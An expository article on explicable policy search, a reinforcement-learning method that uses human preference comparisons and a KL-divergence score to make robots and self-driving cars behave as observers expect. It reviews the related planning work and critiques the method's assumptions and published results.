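# Learning Policies That People Expect: Explicable Policy Search from Preference Comparisons

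## Why a good policy can look wrong to the person watching

Explicable policy search trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, to do its task while behaving as a person watching it expects. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It is meant for cases where the person's expectations are based on mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do or the conditions it works in. An agent that acts well given the true facts may then look odd to the person, who may trust it less and work with it less well.

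*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) introduces the problem with a drone. Normally the drone flies almost straight to its destination, as anyone watching would expect. Now suppose a heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about makes this flight impossible. The drone can either follow a smooth curve with few sharp turns, which is the better route for it, or zigzag. Gong and Zhang think the observer would probably find the zigzag more expected, because it looks more like the straight flight.

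The drone is only an illustration, and the paper's experiments use other tasks. In the example, the zigzag differs from both the drone's best route and the route the observer had in mind, so an agent that could only pick one of those two would never find it.

### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the drone's position and speed. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, such as tilting left. The *dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. The wind is part of the dynamics because it changes where a tilt to the left takes the drone. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, perhaps a large one for arriving and a small deduction for every second in the air. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*,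 the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

Together with a distribution ρ over starting states and a discount factor γ, these elements form a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such a task. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps from now counts as about 35. The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is its *return*, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, usually without knowing the dynamics beforehand.

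The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π and dynamics T is

p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Each step contributes two factors, one for the choice and one for its result. An observer can therefore be surprised in two ways. A drone that tilts left in what looks like still air makes a surprising choice. A drone that heads straight on and slides sideways makes an ordinary choice with a surprising result.

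### Two models of one agent

Explicable policy search uses two Markov decision processes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses one. The two share the same states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor. The agent's process has the true dynamics T_A and the task reward r_A, which a designer wrote. The observer's process has the believed dynamics T_H, which describe what the observer thinks the agent's actions lead to, and the observer's own reward function r_H. T_H and r_H determine the expected policy π_H, which is how it would make sense for the agent to act if the observer were right about the dynamics and the agent cared about what the observer cares about.

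Papers differ in how strictly they tie the observer's expectations to return. *Safe Explicable Planning* (2023) treats the observer as rational, so the most expected behaviour is the one with the highest expected return in the observer's model. Gong and Zhang assume *noisy* rationality, meaning the observer favours high-return behaviour but makes errors. They acknowledge that this assumption may not describe people perfectly.

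*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These moves may be optimal given the car's sensing and steering, but they look reckless to a passenger who assumes the car has the abilities of a human driver.

An agent should not always do what the observer expects, because the observer's model may call for plans that the agent cannot carry out, or can carry out only very inefficiently. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore treat that model as a guide and "not an oracle". Gong (2022) points out in a doctoral dissertation, *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, that the designer may also have put things into the task reward that the observer has never thought about.

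Another remedy is to correct the observer's beliefs, for example by telling the person watching the drone about the wind. *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakrabroti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018) lets a planner trade explanation off against explicable behaviour. Explicable policy search leaves the observer's beliefs as they are. Gong argues that such beliefs are hard to change and that ignoring them can make the observer lose trust in the agent. Difficulty changing beliefs is much more plausible for a deep-seated habit of mind than for ignorance of the wind, so the drone is a slightly awkward example for the method.

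Gong and Zhang look for a policy that does well on both expected return under r_A and an explicability score, which compares the trajectories the agent produces with those the observer expects. A reconciliation weight, λ, sets how much the score counts. At λ = 0, the score has no effect and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Learning from comparisons

The agent starts without knowing T_H or r_H, and Gong and Zhang consider it impractical to ask for them directly. Few passengers could write down a probability distribution over what a car does after braking, but passengers can watch two short clips and pick one.

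Learning from such choices is an established technique called preference-based reinforcement learning. It usually uses a person's choices between behaviours to replace a hand-written reward function, rather than to learn what people expect. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, explains that a suitable reward function is hard to write by hand for many complex tasks. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) adds that comparing two trajectories can be easier than giving one an absolute score, and that every method of this kind needs a model of how people give feedback.

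The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model. Let R₁ be the sum of rewards over segment σ₁ and R₂ the sum over σ₂. Then the probability that the person picks σ₁ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The second form is the logistic function of the difference between the sums, so only that difference matters. When the sums are equal, the person picks each segment with probability 0.5. A difference of 1 raises the probability of picking the segment with the higher sum to about 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises it to about 0.95. The model therefore allows for mistakes and makes them most common when the sums are nearly equal. To learn from the person's choices, the computer searches for a reward function that makes those choices probable.

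The formula doesn't specify what question the person was asked. If they were asked which segment they prefer, the fitted function describes their preferences. Gong and Zhang ask which segment is more expected, and fit what they call a surrogate reward, a single function that stands in for both the dynamics the person believes in and the policy they expect.

### Expected, liked, and good for the task

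So it matters a great deal whether people distinguish between the two questions, and whether either is closely related to how well the agent does its job.

Gong's dissertation describes a robot that delivers packages on a campus. The robot is fully waterproof, but a user who thinks rain might damage it prefers it to stay under cover. This user likes the covered route, and presumably also expects a sensibly designed robot to take it, but it is not the best route. Worse, a robot that learns from this user's choices may assign value to covered paths in themselves and keep taking them in sunshine.

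According to Gong, how the robot should respond to the user's false belief depends on whether anyone is watching. If the user only wants the packages delivered, the robot should correct for the false belief, infer what the user really values, and take the efficient route, however strange it would look. If the user is observing, the robot should respect the belief, even if it does the task less well. Explicable policy search addresses only the second situation.

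In Gong and Zhang's simulated driving study, the car in front slows abruptly on a sleety road. Of 14 valid participants, 12 expected braking to work effectively, but it does not on that road. New participants then saw three learned policies and rated them from 1 to 10. The returns, measured by the task reward, come from their appendix.

| Policy learned from | What the car does | Average return | Average rating |
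|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Steers away at once | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons only | Brakes and stays in lane | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Both (explicable policy search) | Brakes, then steers away | 11.0 | 7.6 |

The policy that did best on the task got the lowest rating. The policy built only from people's answers did worst on the task and did not get the highest rating. With only 11 valid raters, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the ranking of policies can differ depending on whether they are judged by task performance, fit to people's answers, or ratings.

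The study does not separate what people expect from what they like as carefully as its own theory requires. The method depends on asking participants which segment they expect more, but according to the appendix, participants in the training phase selected their "preferred behavior" from each pair. A participant who chooses the behavior they like better provides data about their likes rather than their expectations.

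The formal setting also blurs the distinction between what people expect and what they want. It derives the expected policy from the observer's own reward, so that, errors aside, people expect the agent to do what they want it to do. This is often reasonable, but it fails for a passenger who knows that a taxi's software puts speed first and dislikes it. The passenger expects fast driving but wants slow driving, and the model has no separate term for the reward that an observer ascribes to the agent. The comparisons could still capture the expectation of speed, provided the passenger answers according to what they expect.

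### Explicable, legible, interpretable

*Explicable* behaviour matches what the observer expects, given a goal the observer knows. People can confuse it with *legible* behaviour, which reveals which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing, or with an *interpretable* policy, which has a form that a person can read.

In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) illustrate legible and explicable plans with a robot on a grid that cannot move backwards. When there are three possible goals, a legible plan shows early on which one the robot is heading for. When there is one known goal, the explicable plan goes straight there. The robot may have reason to take another route, since its arm sticks out and might hit a wall, but in the observer's model that plan is needlessly long. They also distinguish *predictable* plans, which leave little doubt about how the robot will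 finish. Several direct routes may all be explicable, while only one lets the observer predict the rest of the route after the first move.

A policy can be interpretable without its behaviour being explicable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that train a decision tree to imitate a neural network, so that a person can follow the policy branch by branch. But even if the rule for flying in strong wind is readable, the flight will still puzzle somebody who cannot see the rule and does not know about the wind.

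### From planning to policy search

The idea began in planning, where a program chooses a sequence of actions in advance. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had people attach task labels to a robot's actions and learned from the labels what made sense to them. A workshop version followed in 2016 and a conference version in 2017. Chakraborti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that paper, later objected that people can label an action they would not have expected. Kulkarni and colleagues instead measured how far a plan was from the plans the observer would expect. Both approaches assumed that each action has one certain outcome, so neither could handle a gusting wind. *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, a 2021 workshop paper, brought the idea to reinforcement learning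 and already had the single surrogate reward. Gong and Zhang's full version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 under the name EPS. Expected behaviour can also be dangerous, such as braking on sleet. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang therefore added safety constraints to explicable planning, and Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) later added safety to the learning method in *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (SEPS). This is largely the work of one research group and its collaborators, with Yu Zhang of Arizona State University a co-author from the 2015 paper to the 2025 one.

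In its 2022 form the method runs as follows:

1. The designer supplies the task reward and chooses λ. The agent starts with an untrained policy, an untrained model of the true dynamics and an untrained surrogate reward.
2. The agent acts in its environment and stores what happens.
3. From the stored data it improves its estimate of the true dynamics.
4. The program picks pairs of segments from the same data, and the observer says which of each pair is more expected.
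5. The program refits the surrogate reward to the answers. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the observer has seen a set number of pairs.
6. Once enough data has accumulated, the agent updates its policy to do well on the task reward and the surrogate reward together, with λ as the weight on the second. Two further terms, which come out of the explicability score, favour randomness in the policy and in the surroundings.
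7. The agent returns to step 2 with the new policy, and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

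## Scoring how expected a behaviour is

An agent needs a numerical score for expectedness to weigh it against task reward. Zhang et al. and Kulkarni et al. score individual plans. Gong and Zhang compare distributions of behaviour because, in their setting, the same policy can produce different behaviour from one run to the next.

### Counting the steps that make sense

Ideally, Zhang and colleagues would look for the plan with the lowest value of

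cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the observer anticipates

where α is a fixed weight. But the anticipated plan is in the observer's head, so they replace the distance with something people can supply. People watch a plan one step at a time and label each step with the task it seems to serve. In one example, a rover must put a resource in a storage area and observe two locations, and the labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". Driving to a resource and loading it counts as "collect". Later the rover drives one square away and then straight back, and the return trip gets no label because it has no visible purpose. The score is the share of steps that have a label:

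explicability = steps with at least one label / all steps

Nobody can label every plan a robot might consider, so Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field to predict the labels. This statistical model labels a whole sequence together, so the label of one step can depend on its neighbours. The planner uses the predicted score to guide its search. In simulated rover problems, where fixed rules stood in for human labellers, the ratio of the predicted score to the true one was generally between 0.5 and 1.5, a wide margin for a score that cannot exceed 1.

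Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot that builds towers from blocks. Some blocks are heavy and take more effort to lift, but they look just like the light ones, so the plan that takes the least effort may include extra moves that seem pointless to anyone watching. Thirteen people labelled videos of two plans for each of eight problems. The new method's plans had an average explicability of 0.98, against 0.78 for the least-effort plans, and people rated them 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, against 6.92. The problems were picked because the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of towers.

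Chakraborti and colleagues object that people can label a step they would not have expected. This applies to one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples, a robot that darkens a room by breaking the light bulbs. Hardly anyone would expect that, but an observer could reasonably label it "darken the room", and the plan would get the maximum score. Averaging over steps is also a problem, because a plan with one absurd step in twenty still scores 0.95.

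### Measuring the distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues return to the distance that Zhang and colleagues could not compute. They can compute it because they assume that someone has written down the observer's model of the agent. The expected plans are the cheapest plans in that model. The program finds the expected plan closest to the agent's plan and measures three distances between them, each running from 0 to 1:

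- The *action distance* is 1 minus the number of different actions the plans share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- The *causal link distance* does the same for links between steps, where one action brings about a condition that the next one needs.
- The *state sequence distance* compares the situations the two plans pass through, moment by moment. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as a complete mismatch.

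A car changing lanes shows why one distance is not enough. People expect the car to switch on its left light and then edge left. A car that edges left and then switches on the light performs the same actions, so the action distance is 0. But the state sequence distance is above 0, because the car edges left with its light off.

To combine the three distances into a single score, Kulkarni and colleagues had people mark each step of a plan as explicable or not. They took the share of explicable steps as the plan's score and fitted a regression that predicts this score from the distances. They did this for a simulated car and for a delivery robot that carries drinks and electronic devices on one tray.

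| | Simulated car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the observer's model | Questionnaire for the labellers | A domain expert |
| Training data | 20 licensed drivers, 159 scored plans | 2 labellers per plan, 40 scored plans |
| Fit of the best regression (R²) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Test | 10 people, 13 problems | 9 people, 8 problems |
| People's scores | Higher for the explicable plan on all 13 | Higher for the explicable plans |
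| Explicable plan cost more than the cheapest | On 7 problems | On all 8 |

R² is the share of the variation in people's scores that the regression accounts for. The best regression in both studies was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A simple linear method reached only 0.54 for the car and 0.31 for the robot, so the relation between distance and expectedness is apparently far from linear. The random forest's high figures may overstate how well it predicts, because the 159 car scores came from only 40 different plans, and a random forest can fit a few dozen points closely without predicting new ones equally well. The test results are better evidence, since new people scored plans for new problems.

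In the delivery study, the most efficient plan was to carry a drink and a device together, sometimes with the cup stacked on top of the device. The explicable plan was to make separate trips. This took the robot longer on every problem, whereas the car could sometimes become explicable by choosing among equally efficient plans.

The hard part of this approach is getting the observer's model. For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues asked the 20 drivers eight questions about how it should behave. All 20 said it should signal before changing lanes, so the researchers included that in the model. They left out two questions that divided the group, because the answers didn't help in building a single model. The model therefore represents majority opinion and doesn't cover the points where people disagree.

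### Why the alternatives matter

A distance score compares the agent's plan with the nearest expected plan and ignores the agent's other options. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that these options matter because an observer should be more surprised when the agent passes over many better plans than when it passes over few.

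They tested this with two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more routes to the goal. A robot followed the same roundabout plan on both. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), participants rated the plan 8.23 on the map with more routes and 7.59 on the other. The difference is small and comes from 22 people (p = 0.04), but it is in the predicted direction.

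Probabilities account for this because they must add up to 1, so each additional good plan leaves less probability for the others. Sreedharan and colleagues also show that the two approaches can rank plans the same way. This happens if the observer has one model of the agent and a plan's probability in that model falls exponentially with its cost. Within a given task, ranking plans by probability is then the same as ranking them by how much more they cost than the best plan, which is one of the distances planners use.

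### Comparing distributions of trajectories

Probabilities are also necessary when chance affects the outcome, as with a gusty wind. The agent's policy π then has no single outcome to measure against an expected plan. It has a distribution over trajectories, p_A, which depends on π and the true dynamics T_A. The observer's model has its own distribution, p_H, which depends on the expected policy π_H and the believed dynamics T_H.

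The obvious score is the average probability, in the observer's model, of the trajectories the agent produces. Gong and Zhang consider this and reject it. They want a trajectory to occur as often as the observer expects, so that doing an expected thing too often should lower the score, just as doing it too rarely should. They therefore use minus the KL divergence between the two distributions:

−KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = −Σ p_A(τ) × log(p_A(τ) / p_H(τ))

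where the sum runs over all trajectories τ and the logarithm is natural. The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and negative otherwise.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a detour or a short route. The observer expects the detour with probability 0.9 and the short route with probability 0.1. Both routes always lead to the goal, and the observer knows this, so the agent and the observer share the same dynamics. If the agent takes each route half the time, its score is −(0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1)) = −0.51.

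| What the agent does | Average probability in the observer's model | −KL score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the short route | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Takes each route half the time | 0.50 | −0.51 |
| Always takes the detour | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Takes the detour 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0 |

The average probability is highest for the agent that always takes the detour, while the KL score is highest for the agent that takes the short route one time in ten.

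Whether that is really more explicable depends on what the 0.9 means. If the observer thinks the agent varies its route, an agent that never varies is a little odd, at least to somebody who watches many runs. But the observer may instead think the agent has one fixed route and be 90% sure that it is the detour. That observer would be content to see the detour every time. The KL score is the same for both observers. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book written from the planning perspective, uses a looser definition, in which behaviour is explicable as long as it conforms to one of the plans the observer expects. By that definition, an agent that always takes the detour cannot become more explicable. The disagreement matters little here, because the difference between −0.11 and 0 is tiny compared with −2.30.

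### The four terms

The probability of a trajectory is a product of choices and results, so its logarithm is a sum. Both distributions have the same starting states, and that factor cancels. What remains is

−KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = E[ Σₜ ( log T_H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + log π_H(aₜ | sₜ) − log T_A(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

where E is the average over trajectories the agent actually produces. The terms with T_H and π_H measure how likely the observer thought each result and each choice. These are the terms that the agent has to learn from people's comparisons. The terms with T_A and π, with their minus signs, become *entropies* when averaged. Entropy measures randomness, so they raise the score when the surroundings or the agent's choices are more random.

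The entropy terms make the agent in the example vary its route. With the observer's terms alone, always taking the detour scores −0.11 and taking it 90% of the time scores −0.33. The varied policy has an entropy of 0.33, which raises its score to exactly 0. The fixed policy has no entropy, so its score stays at −0.11.

One can also group the terms into those that compare choices (π with π_H) and those that compare results (T_A with T_H). When the observer is right about the dynamics, the result terms cancel. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between two policies' trajectories is then the sum of the divergences between their choices, averaged over the states the first policy visits. In the two-route example, the whole score comes from the fork, where the only real choice is made.

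When the observer is wrong about the dynamics, an agent can lose points even while doing what the observer would have chosen. Suppose the observer thinks the drone will hold its course at each step with probability 0.95 and drift with probability 0.05, but in the wind each happens half the time. Every windy step lowers the score by 0.83, however ordinary the drone's choices are, and ten such steps lower it by 8.3. The drone cannot change the wind or the observer's belief about it, but it may be able to fly somewhere sheltered. Gong and Zhang point out that the agent therefore has an incentive to avoid places where the observer's beliefs are wrong.

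The explicability scores that Gong and Zhang publish do not fit their formula. The formula gives a negative KL divergence, which cannot be above 0, yet they report an average score of 94.87 for explicable policy search on the first of four simulated navigation tasks and say they computed it from the four-term expansion. The scores are close to the average returns reported beside them, so they may include the return. If so, subtracting the return leaves −0.66 for explicable policy search on the first task and −4.89 for the agent trained on task reward alone, which is the expected order. On the third task, however, it leaves −2.08 for explicable policy search and −0.03 for the agent trained only on comparisons, although explicable policy search has the highest published score on every task. Without an explanation of the scale, neither the size of these scores nor the ranking is safe to rely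 on.

### Where the KL score gives odd results

If the observer gives the short route probability 0, a policy that takes it once in a thousand runs scores minus infinity, and so does a policy that takes it every time. The agent's score therefore doesn't improve when it goes from always taking the short route to almost never taking it.

A perfectly rational observer, who expects only the best plans, would produce this result all the time. Gong and Zhang's assumption of noisy rationality avoids it for choices by giving every action some probability. Outcomes can still have probability 0, as a skid does for a passenger who is certain that brakes always work.

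Sreedharan and colleagues describe an observer who always allows for a small chance that the agent has malfunctioned or that its workings are unknown, in which case any behaviour is equally likely. If that chance is 1% in the two-route example, the "impossible" short route has probability 0.005, and always taking it scores −5.30. Gong and Zhang get a similar effect more crudely, by clipping the learned values to a fixed range. This prevents a value of minus infinity, but whoever sets the range also decides how low an impossible event scores.

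The KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters too. Gong and Zhang average over what the agent does. Their score therefore heavily penalises behaviour that the observer finds unlikely, but if the agent leaves out something the observer expects, the score may penalise it only slightly. An agent that always takes the detour gets a penalty of only 0.11, even though it never takes the short route. The opposite direction, KL(p_H ‖ p_A), averages over what the observer expects, and the same agent would score minus infinity.

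Gong and Zhang's direction suits this problem better. Observers may expect things the agent cannot do, such as flying straight through a heavy wind, and the opposite direction would then give every available policy a score of minus infinity. Gong and Zhang's direction gives only a small penalty for leaving out one whole way of doing the task in favour of another that the observer also expects. It still penalises a car for changing lanes without signalling, because the observer finds that trajectory unlikely.

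A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't measure how close an unexpected route is to an expected one. If two further routes each have probability 0.001 in the observer's model, always taking either one scores −6.91, even if one follows the detour except for a single sidestep and the other wanders across the whole map. Kulkarni and colleagues' distances would distinguish them. Gong and Zhang regard similarity and probability as separate, equally important aspects of explicability, and leave adding similarity to future work. The problem is milder in continuous settings if the observer's beliefs include some smooth random error, because landing slightly off course is then more probable than landing far off.

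This weakness affects the drone example, where the zigzag counts as more expected than the smooth curve because it resembles the straight flight. Resemblance affects the score only to the extent that the observer's model makes similar flights more probable. The observer believes the air is still, and sharp turns in still air waste effort, so a noisily rational observer could well give the zigzag a lower probability than the curve. Human answers may still support the example, since people can judge by resemblance regardless of what the formula assumes about them.

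### When the observer cannot see the actions

All of this assumes that the observer sees both states and actions. Gong and Zhang note that otherwise only the visible part should count. If the observer sees only states, the relevant probability of moving from one state to the next adds up all the actions that could have caused the move:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a)

The score then compares sequences of states. Hiding the actions can never lower it, because removing information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

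Whether a behaviour looks expected can depend on how much of it the observer sees. If a drone holds a straight line by tilting hard into the wind, someone who sees only its position sees the flight they expected, but someone who also sees the tilt may wonder why it is leaning in what they take to be still air. The mathematics is less convenient when the observer sees only part of the behaviour. The logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms for choices and results, so the four-term expansion no longer holds, and Gong and Zhang develop their method only for an observer who sees everything.

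## From comparisons to a reward function

The agent has to learn two of the four terms in the explicability score, log T_H and log π_H, from people's answers to expectation comparisons. Gong and Zhang think that learning the believed dynamics and the observer's reward separately is possible but impractical, so they fit the surrogate reward u_H instead.

### What an answer reveals

Gong and Zhang in effect assume that the observer picks each segment in proportion to its probability in the observer's own model. Write p_H(σ) for the product of the factors π_H and T_H along segment σ. Then

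P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = p_H(σ₁) / (p_H(σ₁) + p_H(σ₂))

If the first segment has probability 0.09 and the second 0.01, the observer picks the first 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model also gives 90% when the summed rewards of the two segments differ by 2.20, which is log 0.09 − log 0.01. The two formulas agree for every pair if the summed reward of a segment is the logarithm of its probability. Each step can then contribute its own share:

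u_H(sₜ, aₜ) = log T_H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + log π_H(aₜ | sₜ)

The program knows neither term, so it starts with an arbitrary function and adjusts it to minimise the *cross-entropy loss* over all the answers:

loss(u_H) = −Σ ( μ(1) × log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ(2) × log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) )

Here μ records the observer's answer, with μ(1) = 1 and μ(2) = 0 if the observer picked the first segment. Suppose the program gives the first segment a 90% chance. The loss is 0.11 if the observer picks it and 2.30 if the observer picks the other one. For an observer who picks the first segment 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.33. The average loss would be 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.47 for an overconfident 99%, so with enough answers the fitted gap approaches 2.20, which corresponds to a prediction of 90%.

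This works only if people are inconsistent to the right degree. An observer who always picks the likelier segment shows which one is likelier but not by how much, and the training loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example of how this can go wrong in ordinary preference learning. A safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to give a positive reward or −10. Someone who compares single outcomes without error ranks the positive reward above 0 and 0 above −10 whether the positive reward is 9 or 11, even though the risky action is better on average only if that reward is above 10.

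People's choices may also be less noisy than the formula assumes. If the observer who expects the detour with probability 0.9 and the short route with probability 0.1 chooses in proportion to the square of each probability, the fitted gap is 4.39 instead of 2.20. An agent that maximises this u_H plus the entropy of its own choices will then take the detour 98.8% of the time, not 90%. The reconciliation weight λ cannot correct this, because it multiplies both u_H and the entropy terms.

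### Proposition 1

Gong and Zhang's Proposition 1 claims that exactly one reward function reproduces the observer's distribution over trajectories. It is easy to see that there is at least one, since log T_H + log π_H does the job. To show that there is no other, they start from the fact that the summed reward must equal the logarithm of the trajectory's probability up to some constant, C₁. Trajectories can have different lengths, including a single step, so for each step

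u_H = log T_H + log π_H + C₁

A trajectory of two steps would then contain C₁ twice, although the formula allows it only once. So C₁ must be 0.

The argument works only if the constant is the same for every segment length, which the assumption behind it doesn't guarantee. From a given state, the probabilities of all one-step segments add up to 1, and those of all two-step segments separately add up to 1. If u_H is too high by c at every step, every one-step segment gains c and every two-step segment gains 2c, but the proportions within each group stay the same.

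Comparisons between segments of different lengths would reveal c, but they would be strange for people to judge. Ten ordinary steps, each with probability 0.8, have a joint probability of 0.11. Under the formula, a single odd step with probability 0.2 is therefore more expected than the ten ordinary ones, and an observer should pick it 65% of the time, which is hard to believe.

The proof also leaves out the probability of the starting state. This makes no difference when both segments start in the same state, but otherwise the formula doesn't account for how surprising it is to find the agent where it starts. For example, a clip that starts with a car halfway up the verge and shows it steering calmly back to the road may get a high score for every step, even though the car's starting position is surprising.

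### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Preference learning normally compares segments of equal length, so c cancels from the difference between their sums. Knox and colleagues show why the missing constant matters with a simple task in which the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to reach the goal quickly. If the reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet comparisons between segments of equal length come out the same.

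The same thing can happen to the surrogate reward. Suppose one route takes five steps and another takes ten, and every step has probability 0.8 in the observer's model. The correct sums of log probabilities are −1.12 and −2.23, so the shorter route scores higher. Adding 1 per step changes the sums to 3.88 and 7.77, which gives the longer route the higher score.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique function could require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible, so they "simply normalize the learned rewards". Normalising makes the values easier for the policy search to handle, but it sets the missing constant by convention. If it sets the average to 0, for example, the agent gets a positive reward for every step that is more expected than average. The navigation tasks give a penalty of 1 per step, and Gong and Zhang used values of λ between 2.0 and 2.8.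 With λ = 2, a surrogate reward of 0.6 per step would more than offset that penalty. The agents evidently did not linger for long, since their average returns were between 92 and 97 in tasks that give 100 for reaching the goal.

Normalising also upsets the balance between u_H and the entropy terms. Positions in the navigation tasks are continuous, so T_H is a probability density whose value depends on the unit of length. Switching from metres to centimetres lowers log T_H by 9.21 per step in two dimensions. In the exact score, the entropy of the true dynamics rises by the same amount, so the changes cancel. If the program normalises only u_H, they no longer cancel.

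One way to determine the constant is to let segments run past the end of the task. Once a drone has landed and can do nothing more, the observer is certain about what comes next, so the log-probability is log 1 = 0, which gives the program a fixed reference value. Another way is to require that, in every state, exp(u_H) sums to 1 over all possible actions and results, as probabilities must. Adding a constant to u_H would break this requirement. A network that can output any number for any state and action does not satisfy it automatically.

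### Surprising and impossible results

The probability T_H depends on the next state, but Gong and Zhang write u_H as a function of only the state and the action, and their network receives only those two inputs. This loses no information when the state and action determine the next state. In the navigation tasks, however, random noise affects every move, so the same state and action can lead to different next states.

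Recall the drone that holds its course half the time in the wind, while the observer thinks it will do so with probability 0.95. Under the observer's model, the log-probabilities of holding course and drifting are −0.05 and −3.00, which average −1.52 under the true dynamics. Policy search needs only this average. Raising the reward for one result of an action and lowering it for another doesn't change any policy's expected return if the average under the true dynamics stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this *S′-redistribution* in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. So the surrogate doesn't have to be unique to be useful, and a function of state and action could in principle contain all the information the policy search needs.

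But fitting the answers may not produce this average. Suppose the observer compares the drone's step with a step that has probability 1. Under the choice formula, the observer picks the drone's step 49% of the time when the drone holds its course and 5% of the time when it drifts, or 27% overall. A function that must give both cases the same value matches 27% with a value of −1.01, which understates how surprising the step is. In longer segments, the fit may also shift some of the penalty to the state where the agent lands. Clips of a car skidding towards a barrier could then lower the learned value of driving near barriers, even when a car gets there normally.

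If the observer thinks a result is impossible, no finite reward function satisfies Proposition 1, and clipped values can only approximate one that would. If both segments contain a step the observer thinks is impossible, the choice formula becomes 0 divided by 0, although a person can still give an answer. The opposite mismatch, where the observer expects results that never happen, does no harm because the agent never collects the reward for them. Skalse and colleagues note that S′-redistribution allows this reward to take any value.

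### A reward that already looks ahead

An ordinary reward measures the immediate result of a single step. The surrogate also reflects what the observer thinks the step will lead to, because the observer's expectations about a choice depend on its long-term consequences.

Reinforcement learning has a name for this kind of quantity. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards, and let V(s) be the return it can expect from that state overall. The *advantage* is

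A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how good an action is compared with what the state is worth. In the standard mathematical account of a noisily rational agent, which maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, the advantage and the policy carry the same information. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use this relation:

A(s, a) = α × log π(a | s)

where α sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose an observer thinks braking would bring a return of 10 and steering away a return of 8, with α = 1. V is then 10.13, a little above 10 because of the bonus for randomness, and the advantages are −0.13 and −2.13. The observer expects the car to brake with probability 0.88 and to steer with probability 0.12, and the logarithms of these numbers are again −0.13 and −2.13.

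For such an observer, the surrogate is therefore

u_H = log T_H + A_H / α

where A_H is the advantage according to the observer's own beliefs and reward. An observer who cares only about arrival may give no reward at all to the first few seconds of a flight, but u_H already distinguishes good first moves from bad ones. It does so for one particular goal, which matters when the goal changes.

### Outcomes, decisions and expectations

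Gong and Zhang's choice formula resembles a model that other researchers developed for ordinary preferences. The usual assumption in preference learning is that people compare *partial returns*, the sums of reward within each segment. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare *regret*, the extent to which the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones:

regret(σ) = −Σₜ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))))

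Here A* is the advantage under the best policy. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, suppose one segment takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose between them at random. But the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, and almost anyone would prefer the first.

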